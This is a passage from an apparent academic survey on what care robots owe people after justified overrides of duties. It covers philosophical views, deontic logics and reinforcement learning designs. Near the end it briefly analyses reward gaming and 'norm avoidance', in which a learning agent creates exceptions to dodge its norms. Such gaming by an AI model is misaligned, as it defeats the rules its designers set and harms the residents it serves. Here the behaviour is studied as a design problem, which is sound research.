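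Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why we should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Getting from regret to an obligation would take another step, because an agent can fail to act on a reason without owing anyone anything, as the charity donor example shows.

Feinberg's example doesn't establish this step for every overridden duty, because the hiker also gained at the owner's expense. Perhaps he should pay for the food for the same reason that a shopper should. We can test this by supposing that he broke in only to save a stranger and took nothing for himself. The owner still seems entitled to a new window, which suggests that infringing the right matters in itself, though it is less clear whether the hiker or the stranger should pay. Care robots are usually like the hiker in this second case, since they gain nothing by calling a nurse.

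Williams's view also raises a logical problem, which McConnell (1978) sets out in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*. If an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, it seems to follow that the agent ought to do both. But if "ought" implies "can", an agent who can't do both has no such obligation, which is a contradiction. Williams avoided this by denying that two separate obligations always add up to an obligation to do both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees that moral conflicts occur but finds this solution too crude, and would keep the inference when the agent can do both. Without that inference, a robot that ought to remind one resident and fetch a book for another couldn't conclude that it ought to do both, even if it had time for both.

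### Only ordinary obligations remain

The philosophers Earl Conee and Terrance McConnell deny that there are genuine dilemmas. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) quotes Conee calling a conflict between two absolute obligations "absolutely, unconditionally, and not merely prima facie incredible".

McConnell argues that regret doesn't show that the agent failed in a duty, because regret is appropriate whenever something good is lost or something bad happens, even if nobody could have avoided it. An agent who has taken the least bad option can't sensibly regret taking it, but can regret having had only bad options. McConnell points out that calling the appropriate feeling remorse, which implies wrongdoing, assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

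The feeling may also have a psychological explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral dilemmas suggests that moral emotions are automatic reactions, probably products of evolution. People would then tend to feel bad whenever they acted against a norm that usually holds, even when they were justified. The dissertation *How Should One Feel?* (2002) goes further, arguing that a truly admirable agent would not feel guilt or remorse after a dilemma.

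These arguments are about feelings, so the agent might still owe someone an apology. McConnell later based such amends on the moral values they promote, which would make them a matter of ordinary decency, like the coach's tips for Belinda. This view is attractive for a designer because a robot with general duties to be honest and considerate might not need a special duty for overrides. But the robot would still have to know who needs its consideration. A general duty to be considerate wouldn't explain why the robot should put the man whose refusal it reported ahead of another resident who might enjoy a chat more.

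Sayre-McCord agrees that violating an obligation may leave the agent with something to explain, apologise for or compensate, but denies that this makes the action wrong. We can owe people an apology for disappointing their legitimate expectations even if we did the right thing. He cites Adam Smith's view of Oedipus and Jocasta, who married without knowing they were mother and son. Smith called them "piacular", meaning that they had something to atone for although they were not guilty. Sayre-McCord's view also explains why the charity donor owes nothing, since choosing among equally needy people isn't wrong if none of them has a particular claim on one's help.

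This view rejects Marcus's guilt but is compatible with Feinberg's compensation, and a designer needs only the compensation. The remaining dispute is whether the agent's obligation is left over from the original duty or is a new one created by disappointing someone.

### Only outcomes matter

Lucas and Comstock (2015) argue in *Do machines have prima facie duties?* that machines may eventually have just one duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare. An action satisfices if its expected effect on happiness is good enough, even if another action would be better. They reason that human beings have this one overriding duty and that machines have the same duties as human beings.

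They contrast EthEl with an imaginary successor called HedonMed, which would find all the actions that are good enough and do any one of them. HedonMed would usually respect a patient's autonomy, because people are happier when they feel in control, but would override it in the rare cases where welfare required it. If it lacked the time or information to finish its calculations, it would use rules of thumb that resemble Ross's duties until it could.

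Lucas and Comstock exaggerate the difference between the two robots. The Andersons' rule for notifying makes no exception for autonomous refusals, yet Lucas and Comstock suppose that EthEl would never override a fully autonomous decision. They also suppose that EthEl stops calculating when it reaches a conclusion that violates a prima facie duty, even though the purpose of its principle is to determine which duties to override.

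The two approaches differ more in what they imply about making amends. Lucas and Comstock don't discuss what a machine owes after an override, but on their theory an explanation or apology would be an action like any other, worth choosing for the happiness it produced. Telling the resident why the nurse came might calm him and make him more willing to take his next dose. A bad attempt at repair might do harm, and HedonMed would have to foresee that. In an example that Lucas and Comstock use for another purpose, a guest who is fifteen minutes late for a friend's wedding offers him $15 to make up for it, and the friend is offended because the offer suggests that the guest doesn't understand friendship.

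This view has the advantage of limiting how much an agent has to do, since the agent can stop when further amends would do too little good. But it may require too little. If an explanation and silence are both good enough, HedonMed may choose silence even when the explanation would do more good.

It is also unclear what counts as good enough. Lucas and Comstock define an adequate decision as one that makes some people happier "without costing anyone unhappiness", which would rule out most overrides. Yet they approve of a doctor who leaves Paul in slight pain in order to give the medication to Peter, who would die without it. Presumably they would accept small losses for large gains.

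The deeper objection is Ross's complaint that Moore's theory treats the person let down as one possible beneficiary among many. Norcross (1991) defends a form of consequentialism in *Moral conflicts and moral psychology* on which it can be rational to regret having done the best thing. It doesn't require agents to maximise the good, and it evaluates more than the choice of actions. This may explain the regret, but not why the agent owes anything to one person in particular. Lucas and Comstock could say that "make it up to people you let down" is a good rule of thumb, because people trust those who follow it. HedonMed would then follow the rule, but drop it once it had time to work out that a particular apology was useless.

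### The makers or users owe it

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that moral decisions belong to particular people in a way that decisions about mathematics or engineering do not. In his example, Adam has to decide whether doctors should go on treating his father, who is in a coma. He asks an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps easily that night. Sparrow thinks Adam has hardly thought about the decision, although it would be fine for him to trust an app to calculate a mortgage. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be about his own decision, not the app's.

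Sparrow argues that a machine can't make decisions that are its own in this sense, because we can't make sense of it feeling remorse, or imagine guilt ruining its life or forgiveness transforming it. He concludes that the designers, the users, or both are responsible for what it does, even in situations they couldn't anticipate.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, in a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. She argues that algorithms can't be moral agents because they don't feel pleasure or pain. When Google's VisionAI turned out to be racist, people were outraged at those who had designed and deployed it, not at the algorithm.

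Sparrow's argument is about who is responsible for a decision more than who owes what after a justified one. A company can owe a customer a refund without being able to feel remorse, so a machine's lack of remorse doesn't by itself show that it owes nothing. But EthEl has no money to pay compensation, and nobody could hold it to a debt, so in practice people will have to provide whatever costs money.

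If the care home owes the resident an explanation, it can still have EthEl deliver it, just as a company can have software issue a refund. The robot would also have to report its overrides to someone who could act on them. Sparrow's phrase "designers or users" is too vague to be useful here, because the manufacturer may not know that the resident exists and the home's manager may never hear that he objected. Sparrow thinks the difficulty of taking responsibility can be a strong reason not to use AI when the stakes are high. For a medication reminder, naming someone in advance to answer for the robot's overrides would probably be enough.

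### The machine should act as if it owed something

A designer could also leave the machine's moral status open and have it do what an agent with residual obligations would do. The best argument for this is that the resident wants to know why the nurse came, and his interest in knowing that doesn't depend on whether the robot is a moral agent.

Sussman (2014) offers some indirect support in discussing Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. He thinks the driver should be moved to seek forgiveness, although there is nothing to forgive. We would find something badly wrong with a driver who worked out beforehand that he didn't need to be forgiven and so never asked. A robot that said nothing because it had calculated that it was right to call the nurse might seem cold in the same way.

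However, we want the driver to ask for forgiveness because a decent person would be shaken, and we have no reason to think that the robot is. Sparrow argues that machines could at best offer "a shallow simulacrum of ethics", and that nothing a machine produces could show whether it has the feelings it expresses. A robot that says it feels terrible may therefore mislead the resident. It could instead explain its decision without claiming any feelings, by saying, "I told the nurse at 2 p.m. that you hadn't taken your painkiller, because you would soon have been in pain." Whether people would accept an apology from a machine is a separate, empirical question.

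Routine amends can also go wrong. Yaacov (*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, 2025) observes that when large infrastructure projects harm many people, the compensation is often blunt and statistical, with little regard for individual lives. He counts this as a moral loss in itself. A robot that recited the same apology after every override would make a mistake like the wedding guest's.

### A case that separates these views

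In everyday cases, the five views often lead to the same behaviour. EthEl might explain itself to the resident because it owes him an explanation, because explaining is decent, because it will calm him, because the care home owes it to him, or because its designer wanted it to act as if it owed him one. To tell the views apart, we need a case in which making amends requires some sacrifice and brings no later benefit, and the person let down will never find out.

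Suppose a resident who is moving abroad asks the robot to put flowers from the garden on her husband's grave on the anniversary of his death, and the robot promises to do it. On the day, another resident falls, and the robot rightly stays with him until help arrives. By then the cemetery has closed. The robot could take the flowers the next day, but would then miss an hour of reading to a resident who would enjoy the company. The woman has left no address, and nobody else visits the grave. The robot's choice will not affect its later behaviour or anyone's trust in it.

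Going the next day would be a way of making up for the breach, not of keeping the promise, which was for the anniversary.

| View | What the robot does the next day | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent owes something | Takes the flowers | It owes this to the woman, and an hour of reading is probably not important enough to override it |
| Only ordinary obligations remain | Depends on the source of the obligation | Breaking a promise may be enough to create one, but if amends matter only for the good they do, the robot should read |
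| Only outcomes matter | Reads to the resident | The flowers would make nobody happier |
| The makers or users owe it | Tells the manager about the broken promise | The home let the robot make promises to residents, so the staff have to decide what to do |
| The machine should act as if it owed something | Depends on the reason for the policy | If the policy exists only to benefit people, it gives no reason to go in this case |

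Sayre-McCord's view is hard to apply here. The woman will never feel disappointed, but she expected flowers to be on the grave, not just to believe they were there. If an expectation can be disappointed without the person knowing, the robot still has something to make up for.

On the outcome view, if nobody would ever know and the flowers would benefit nobody, the robot could have ignored the promise on the anniversary itself just to read someone a story. Many people will find this hard to accept. Anyone who thinks the robot should have kept the promise in that case has already rejected the idea that only outcomes matter, and has little reason to return to that idea when deciding what the robot owes the next day.

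The resident who misses the reading is a real person who would enjoy it, and that counts against taking the flowers. Ross's rough formula for promises doesn't clearly favour the flowers either, because it multiplies the value of the promised benefit, so a promise of something worth nothing would have no weight, however large the multiplier. To defend taking the flowers with this formula, we would have to say that it is good for the woman to have her wish carried out even if she never knows.

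Real robots can seldom confirm that all these conditions hold. A relative might visit the grave, or the woman might write to ask. HedonMed would then lack the information to finish its calculation and would use its rules of thumb instead, which might well include making amends. So even a designer who cares only about outcomes has a reason to make small amends the default and let more urgent duties override them.

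### Which overrides leave the most behind

A robot can't make amends for every duty it overrides. The value-driven agent overrides two duties just by warning a patient, and if it tried to make up for both every time, it would have little time for anything else. It needs some way to tell which overridden duties leave it with obligations.

The examples suggest that an overridden duty leaves the agent with the most obligation when a particular person had a claim on the agent. A promise gives the promisee such a claim, and a right gives one to its holder, such as the owner of the cabin. A role can also create one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, lifeguards have obligations to swimmers that most other people don't have. Marcus's doctor may therefore owe something to the family of the patient he couldn't save, if both patients were already his.

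People can also give up their claims, as the patient who refused the antibiotic did, so how far an agent fell short of a duty is a poor guide to what it still owes.

| Override | Who had a claim | What plausibly remains |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise to one resident to help another | The resident who had the promise | Explain and offer another time |
| Telling a nurse that a resident refused his medication | The resident, who wanted to decide for himself | Tell him what the robot reported and why |
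| Taking control of a car | The driver | Explain once the car is safe |
| Interrupting a round of visits to find a nurse | The residents still waiting, though their claims are weak | Visit them later |
| Warning a patient when it could have looked for a task | Nobody in particular | Probably nothing |
| Reminding a patient when it could have charged its battery | Nobody | Charge the battery |

How the agent carries out an override also affects what it still owes. In Yaacov's example, a care robot looks after Mr Johnson, a man with severe cognitive impairment who is resisting essential treatment and endangering himself and others. The robot sedates him as little as possible, guides him gently and reassures him. This still overrides his wishes, but it leaves much less to make up for than restraining him by force. MedEthEx can only compare the actions it is given, so someone would have to add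 the gentler action to the list. Yaacov argues instead that systems like MedEthEx can't find such a response because they apply a single moral perspective to each decision. That is not quite right, since a single clause of MedEthEx can set limits on several duties at once.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lisa Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that violating them causes a loss that no one should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. If an agent rightly saves one patient and another dies, nothing it does afterwards will compensate the one who died. It may still owe the family an honest account of what happened, even though this repairs very little.

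A robot that reminds a patient instead of charging overrides its duty to charge. It then has a reason to charge later, but it owes nobody an apology. If its battery runs out before a resident calls for help, she has a claim because the robot failed to come, regardless of why its battery was low.

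## Deriving residual obligations in deontic logic

Suppose a designer decides that a robot owes a resident an explanation when it notifies a nurse against his wishes. The robot will override many other duties too, so it would be better for it to derive what it owes from general rules than to have a separate instruction for each case. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, provides several ways to do this.

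Standard deontic logic, which goes back to the philosopher G. H. von Wright in 1951, adds the symbol O to ordinary logic, where O(p) means "it ought to be that p". O(p) is true if p holds in every ideal world, that is, every possible world where everyone does what they ought to do.

### Obligations that follow a violation

Standard deontic logic has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when someone violates another obligation. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave the best-known example in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go.

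These four sentences seem consistent, but standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from them. In every ideal world the man goes, and in every ideal world he tells his neighbours if he goes, so he ought to tell them. But he isn't going, so he also ought not to tell them. The robot's rules can have the same structure:

1. Do not notify the nurse.
2. If you do not notify her, do not tell the resident that you did.
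3. If you notify her, tell the resident and say why.

If the robot notifies the nurse, the first two rules imply that it ought not to tell the resident, while the third implies that it ought to.

Dropping the second rule removes the contradiction but leaves a stranger problem, the pragmatic oddity. *Reasoning about Obligations* (van der Torre, 1997) illustrates it with a broken promise. You should keep your promise, and if you haven't, you should apologise. Once you have broken it, standard deontic logic implies that you ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it. It likewise implies that the robot ought both to leave the nurse alone and to explain to the resident why it called the nurse.

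Keeping track of time does not avoid these problems in every case. The robot notifies the nurse first and explains later, but some contrary-to-duty obligations apply to the violation itself, such as "if you notify the nurse, do it discreetly". Notifying her discreetly implies notifying her, which the first rule forbids. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, discuss an example with the same structure, in which you ought not to kill, but if you do, you ought to kill gently. They argue that the problem comes from dividing worlds only into ideal and non-ideal, which leaves no way to express that some non-ideal worlds are better than others.

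A common solution is to rank possible worlds from best to worst. "If B, then it ought to be that A" is then true if A holds in the best worlds where B is true.

| Rank | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Does not notify the nurse, and has nothing to explain |
| 2 | Notifies the nurse and explains this to the resident |
| 3 | Notifies the nurse and says nothing |

In the best world overall, the robot doesn't notify the nurse, so it ought not to. In the best world where it does notify her, it explains, so if it notifies her, it ought to explain. These obligations don't contradict each other because the first concerns all worlds and the second concerns only those where the robot notifies her.

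*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) argues that a logic should handle such cases as easily as people do. It proposes a simpler approach, in which a program uses obligations only to rule out possibilities, never as premises for further conclusions. This blocks the step from "he ought to go" to "he ought to tell them".

### Cancelled and overshadowed obligations

Chisholm's man fails to do what he ought to do, but the robot has a good reason for notifying the nurse, because the resident will soon be in pain. The designer has to decide how that reason affects the robot's duty not to notify the nurse.

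Van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, distinguish two ways an obligation can stop guiding an agent. Another obligation can cancel it, so it is no longer in force. The agent can also violate it, which overshadows it but leaves it in force. Van der Torre points out that this is why people have to pay fines for breaking rules.

Prakken and Sergot's rules for a holiday cottage illustrate the difference. The first rule is that there must be no fence, the second is that if there is a fence, it must be white, and the third is that if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. An owner by the sea who puts up a white fence violates none of these rules, because the third defeats the first. An inland owner who puts up a white fence obeys the second rule but still violates the first, and must pay any fine for that violation.

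The robot might also have a rule to notify the nurse if harm is near. If this rule works like the rule about the sea, it cancels the duty not to notify her. The robot then violates nothing by notifying her, so it has no contrary-to-duty obligation to explain. If the duty stays in force, the robot violates it and has to explain.

| Situation | Resident's claim | What the robot owes |
|---|---|---|
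| He asks the robot to fetch the nurse | He has given it up | Nothing |
| He objects, harm is near, and the logic cancels his claim | Cancelled | Nothing |
| He objects, harm is near, and the logic keeps his claim in force | Overshadowed | An explanation |
| He objects, no harm is near, and the robot notifies the nurse by mistake | Overshadowed | An explanation and an admission of the mistake |

A designer might try to avoid this choice by wording the rule as "If you notify the nurse, explain", which applies whenever the robot notifies her, whether or not the resident's claim is still in force. But the robot would then also explain itself to a resident who had asked it to fetch the nurse. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, faced the same problem when they programmed the cottage rules. The rule about colour would have applied to any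 fence, including one by the sea, so they made the exception for the sea apply to both rules.

### Prima facie obligations that stay in force

Van der Torre argues that overriding one of Ross's duties cancels it as an actual obligation, or duty proper, but only overshadows it as a prima facie obligation. The robot's designer needs this distinction because the robot was right to notify the nurse but still violated a prima facie duty, and the rule about explaining can depend on that violation.

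Some exceptions cancel a rule completely and leave no residual obligation. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (van der Torre and Tan 1999) studies such rules, for example "normally, there should be no fence". It treats any breach as a violation unless a more specific rule overrides the original one, which limits criminals' chances to excuse themselves by claiming an exception. If a designer used this logic for "normally, do not notify the nurse", impending harm would cancel the duty, and the robot would have nothing to explain.

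Van der Torre and Tan's *An Update Semantics for Prima Facie Obligations* gives a separate logic for Ross's duties. It compares worlds in pairs and records the strength of the strongest duty that favours one world over the other, or 0 if there is none. In our example, the duty not to notify favours worlds without notification at strength 1. The rule about approaching harm favours notification at strength 2, because it is more specific and conflicts with the first duty. Notification therefore takes precedence when harm is near.

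The losing strength of 1 remains in the model, so a program could look it up after the robot has acted. Van der Torre and Tan test for violations of a duty proper by comparing the two strengths. To find violations of a prima facie duty, a program would only have to check whether the losing strength is above 0. Their logic for ordinary exceptions doesn't allow this, because the exception erases the earlier preference.

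A prima facie duty can also become a duty proper again if the agent violates the duty that overrode it, or a third duty overrides the overriding duty. This is called reinstatement. For example, suppose you ought to break a promise to prevent a disaster, but you don't prevent it. You should then at least keep the promise, because violating one duty is better than violating two. Similarly, if the robot can't find the nurse, it should go back to keeping the resident's refusal private rather than tell another resident.

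Reinstatement restores the agent's original duty, but Ross's duty to make it up to someone is a further obligation. For example, once the nurse knows about the refusal, the robot can no longer keep it from her, but it can still explain.

Van der Torre also thinks that agents shouldn't create these conflicts. He imagines someone who doesn't want to go to a birthday party and deliberately leaves her coffee machine on, so that she has to rush home and turn it off. She does then have an obligation to go home, but she was wrong to leave the machine on. By the same reasoning, a robot that had to call the nurse because it forgot to give the morning reminder would be more at fault than one that had reminded the resident on time.

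### Compensation chains

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, build the repair into the rule itself. They write *a* ⊗ *b* for "do *a*; failing that, do *b*", where *b* makes up for violating *a*. If the agent fails to do *b* as well, a third item can make up for that. The robot's chain might be:

do not notify the nurse ⊗ tell the resident and say why ⊗ ask the nurse to tell him

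A program can build such a chain from separate rules. Suppose one rule is "if the resident objects, do not notify the nurse", and another is "if he objects and you notify her anyway, explain". Governatori and Rotolo's logic combines them into "if he objects, do not notify the nurse; failing that, explain". The prohibition on notifying her stays in force after the robot violates it. Explaining is an acceptable but less ideal alternative.

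Some chains require nothing of the robot. "Do not notify the nurse; failing that, notify her" is satisfied whatever the robot does. A program could detect and reject such chains.

The second obligation in the chain takes effect when the agent violates the first. If a stronger duty defeats the first obligation, the agent can violate it only if it remains in force. So if approaching harm cancels the robot's duty not to notify, the robot never becomes obliged to explain.

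One of Governatori and Rotolo's rules for combining chains suggests a way round this. Suppose the resident's objection gives the robot one chain and the approaching harm gives it another:

- persuade him to take the drug; failing that, do not notify the nurse; failing that, explain
- persuade him to take the drug; failing that, notify the nurse; failing that, phone the doctor.

The robot can't satisfy the second item of both chains. Their rule drops that item and derives "persuade him; failing that, explain", which is what we want. But applying the rule the other way round gives "persuade him; failing that, phone the doctor", even though the robot has notified the nurse. The rule doesn't depend on which duty was stronger or which one the robot violated, so a designer would have to add this information.

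Chains also carry a risk. Governatori and Rotolo suggest that someone subject to such a norm can read it as a choice between complying and accepting the sanction. A robot that read its chain this way might treat ignoring a resident's wishes as acceptable as long as it gave an explanation. To prevent that, the designer should let the robot move past the first item in the chain only when a stronger duty requires it.

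### Horty's default logic

The philosopher John Horty developed a logic in which agents derive their obligations from reasons of different strengths. Parent (2011), in *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic*, and Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, both set it out. The agent has some known facts, a set of default rules of the form "if X, do Y", and an order of priority among the rules. A scenario is a set of rules that the agent might act on. Within a scenario, a rule is:

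- triggered if its condition follows from the facts and from what the scenario already requires
- conflicted if the facts and the scenario's requirements rule out what it requires
- defeated if a stronger triggered rule requires something incompatible with it
- binding if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated.

The agent should act on a proper scenario, which contains exactly the rules that are binding in it.

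In Baum and colleagues' example, a delivery robot should wait if someone is standing on a narrow bridge, because crossing would push that person into the water. It should also rescue anyone who is drowning. If one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge that leads to them, both rules are triggered. Rescuing has priority, so the only proper scenario contains just the rescue rule. If the robot pushes the second person into the water while crossing, the rescue rule will also require it to pull that person out, but only because that person is drowning, and neither rule requires it to apologise for the push.

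The same definitions apply to the care robot. Suppose the resident objects, harm is near, the robot's battery is low, and the resident is talking to a visitor. The robot can't notify the nurse and charge its battery at the same time, and the rule about harm has the highest priority.

| Rule | Triggered? | Conflicted? | Defeated? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If harm is near, notify the nurse | Yes | No | No | Yes |
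| If the resident objects, do not notify the nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| If the battery is low, charge it now | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| If he is talking to someone, speak quietly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| If he is asleep, dim the lights | No | No | No | No |

The rules about the resident's objection and the battery are triggered but not binding, because they apply to the situation but a stronger rule overrides them. This makes them natural candidates for residual obligations.

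This method distinguishes overriding a claim from being released from it. If the resident withdraws his objection, the rule is no longer triggered and is removed from the list, just as Ross's agent owes nothing to a friend who has called off their meeting. The method also works for dilemmas. If a doctor can save only one of two patients and neither rule has priority, there are two proper scenarios. Whichever one the doctor acts on, the rule about the other patient is triggered but not binding.

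The override record shows how far the agent fell short on a duty and whom it let down. The list would usefully add the condition that triggered the losing rule and the rule that defeated it. These two items are most of what the robot needs for an explanation such as "You asked me not to tell the nurse, but you would soon have been in a lot of pain."

Some of the candidates are false, however. The robot owes nobody an apology for not charging its battery. Parent discusses a subtler case from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, in which you borrow a book from a friend who turns out to have stolen it from a library. In Horty's logic, the rule about returning the book to your friend is triggered but defeated, so the list includes a possible obligation to the thief. Dancy thinks that in this case, borrowing the book gives you no reason at all to return it to your friend. A designer could fix this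 by making the rule apply only to books borrowed from their owners, but would have to foresee the problem.

The robot also needs a rule for what each candidate requires, such as "if you acted against someone's objection, tell that person what you did and why". Parent shows that Horty's logic can handle such rules with a three-part example: do not break your promise; if you break it, apologise; if you break it and don't apologise, be ashamed. At first only the rule against breaking the promise is binding. After the agent breaks the promise, only the rule about apologising is binding, and if the agent doesn't apologise, only the rule about shame is. For this to work in the care robot, the program has to add "I notified the nurse although he objected" to the known facts before it works out what to do next.

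### Running such rules on a computer

Hatschka and colleagues use answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver searches for sets of conclusions that satisfy them. They represent each obligation as a penalty that the solver incurs if its answer omits the obligation. The solver minimises penalties at the highest priority level first, then at the next level down.

In one of their examples, a woman is due to meet a friend for dinner but has to take her child to hospital. Leaving out the obligation to help the child incurs a level 3 penalty, while leaving out the obligation to meet the friend incurs a level 2 penalty, so the answer contains the obligation to help the child. It can't also contain the obligation to meet the friend, because their program requires the woman to do everything the answer lists as obligatory. The only record of the obligation to the friend is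 the level 2 penalty, so a programmer who wanted to know whom the woman had let down would have to check which penalties the answer incurred.

A contrary-to-duty obligation takes only one more line. For example, the programmer could add a penalty that applies if the woman doesn't meet her friend and the answer doesn't include an obligation to phone the friend. But the penalty would also apply if the friend had called off the dinner, unless the programmer added an exception.

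### What the designer still has to decide

None of these logics can derive what would make up for an override. In every version of the robot's rules, we had to write "tell the resident and say why" ourselves. The derivations would be just as valid if the rule required the robot to offer him $15 instead.

The designer also has to settle how strong the repair is and when the robot has done enough.

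| Approach | How strong the repair is | When it is discharged |
|---|---|---|
| Prima facie logic | More specific duties override the general ones they conflict with | Not specified, because the published version leaves out time |
| Compensation chains | The repair ranks below the original duty, but has no rank against unrelated duties | When the agent does it, though there is no deadline after which the next item applies |
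| Default logic | The designer sets its priority | The designer has to add a condition, such as "if you have not yet told him" |
| Penalties | The designer sets a level and a weight | Not specified, since the basic rule applies for as long as the original act remains undone |

The strength of the repair matters when another duty conflicts with it. Suppose another resident falls before the robot can explain itself. Helping should take priority, so the rule about explaining is triggered but not binding, and joins the list of candidates. If every candidate requires an explanation, the robot also owes the first resident an explanation for the delay, and any further delay would add another. A designer could avoid this by treating the delayed explanation as a reinstated duty, so that the robot gives it once, when it is free.

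In default logic, a rule such as "if you notified the nurse, tell the resident" stays binding after the robot has told the resident. A robot that recalculates its obligations ten times a second might keep repeating itself. Adding the condition "if you have not yet told him" solves this, but the designer then has to define what counts as telling him. The resident may not have heard, or the nurse may already have explained everything.

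The resident may also not want to hear about what the robot did. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) attaches conditions of this kind to each norm. In its example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the small leather boxes used in Jewish prayer, unless it is night. The robot's rule could likewise be to tell the resident what it did and why, unless he has asked it not to bring the matter up again.

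## Building residual obligations into agents that plan and learn

A robot that can derive what it owes must still act on the result. Many agents learn their behaviour from rewards or follow plans they revise as they go, and neither kind uses deontic logic in quite the way the last section described. Researchers have built several such agents that set one duty aside for another, and their designs and test results show what the agents do next.

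### Why a penalty need not produce repair

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state. The usual way to teach it a duty is to reduce its reward when it violates the duty. This discourages violations but gives the agent no reason to make up for one.

Suppose a care robot loses *p* points for notifying a nurse against a resident's wishes, and explaining this to the resident takes time in which it could have earned 2 points elsewhere. Once it has notified the nurse, it scores 2 points more by saying nothing than by explaining, however large *p* is. Raising *p* makes the robot notify less often, but doesn't make it more likely to explain afterward, because it loses those points either way.

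Rewarding the explanation creates a different problem. If the robot earns *r* points for explaining, notifying and explaining earns it a total of *r* − *p* − 2. When *r* is greater than *p* + 2, the robot gains by calling nurses for no reason so that it can explain itself afterwards. Deducting *q* points when the robot leaves the resident without an explanation is safer. If *q* is greater than 2, the robot explains, and it still loses points by notifying unnecessarily. But the program can deduct *q* only if the state records that the robot owes an explanation.

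Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, automated the penalties. A theorem prover applies a set of ranked norms to each state, and the agent loses a fixed amount whenever the prover derives that the norms forbid its action. Neufeld tested this on a small version of the game Pac-Man in which a norm forbids eating ghosts, although a ghost is worth 200 points. Over 1,000 games, an ordinary agent ate 0.851 ghosts per game and an agent with penalties ate 0.142. Neufeld then added a permission to eat the ghost that overrode the prohibition. The agent's ghost count, win rate and average score then matched the ordinary agent's exactly, so the overridden prohibition had no measured effect on its play.

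One of the two limits of the method that Neufeld describes concerns overrides. If a parent speeds to get a dying child to hospital, the stronger norm overrides the speed limit, so the program treats speeding as compliant and applies no penalty. Neufeld thinks this is right when the conflict is outside the agent's control, but might want a penalty when the agent's own actions caused the conflict.

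The other limit concerns contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose an agent ought to do *a*, ought to do *b* if it doesn't do *a*, and could also do *c*. It can take only one action at a time, so the program infers from the duty to do *a* that *b* and *c* are both forbidden. This inference allows no exceptions, so it defeats the rule that requires *b*. The agent then receives the same penalty for *b*, which makes up for the violation, as for *c*, which doesn't. Neufeld suggested grading the penalties by how much of the set of norms an action violates.

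*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a later thesis, partly addresses this problem. It extends Neufeld's framework with an advisor that works out which norms apply by comparing arguments from models of the user, the manufacturer and other stakeholders. Alcaraz describes the agent's penalty in Neufeld's framework as depending on how many violations it has just committed. Counting violations would distinguish *b*, which breaks one norm, from *c*, which breaks two.

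A duty to explain that depends on violating a norm would not help after an override. Alcaraz distinguishes failing to comply with a norm from violating it, and an agent that breaks a norm while an exception applies has only failed to comply. Alcaraz notes that this would still be a violation on a prima facie reading, but adopts definitions that treat the stronger consideration as an exception. A designer could still use the distinction by making the duty to explain depend on non-compliance instead.

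If a learning agent can override duties without consequence, it may also seek out chances to do so. Alcaraz calls the general problem norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms, for instance by creating the exception itself. A care robot might learn to skip the morning reminder because, once harm is near, it is allowed to call the nurse and get on with other tasks. Requiring the robot to explain every override would make this slightly less attractive.

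### A drone's second attempt

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show how to check what an agent will do after a violation. In their logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever its best policies guarantee, where the best policies are those with the highest expected reward. Their example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. Each move has a 70% chance of succeeding, and otherwise the wind blows the drone in another direction.

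In one example, a high reward on a checkpoint gives a drone a duty to reach it on the next move with a probability of at least 0.7. If the wind blows the drone north towards a children's playground instead, it acquires a contrary-to-duty obligation to return to its starting point with a probability of at least 0.6, so that it can try again. This obligation was tested by forcing the drone north and checking whether it held from there.

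A designer could use this method to find out before deployment how an agent will recover from a mistake. But the drone missed the checkpoint by accident, not because a stronger duty prevailed. It goes back because the checkpoint still offers a high reward, so the visit is an unfinished task, like EthEl's interrupted rounds. The check also begins from the drone's position after the slip, so a drone that had started there would have the same obligation.

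Another experiment by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas shows how ignoring the past can limit an agent. The drone had to either avoid the playground or visit the checkpoint, where staff would inspect its cargo. Avoiding the playground gave an expected utility of just under 120, while visiting the checkpoint gave less than 40. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain that the checkpoint would have been the better choice if the drone could have switched to the faster northern route afterward. It could not switch because its policy depended only on the current state, which did not include whether the drone had been inspected. The value-driven agent has a similar limitation, since none of its perceptions records an override.

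### Learning which reason wins

Baum and colleagues designed their delivery robot to learn its priorities from criticism. It starts without any moral rules. After each action, a "moral judge" (a person or a program) may tell it what it should have done and why, for example that it should have rescued someone who was drowning, because they were drowning. The robot adds this rule if it is new and ranks it above every rule it had just acted on. If two rules conflict and neither ranks higher, the robot picks one at random, so it may get the same conflict wrong until the judge objects.

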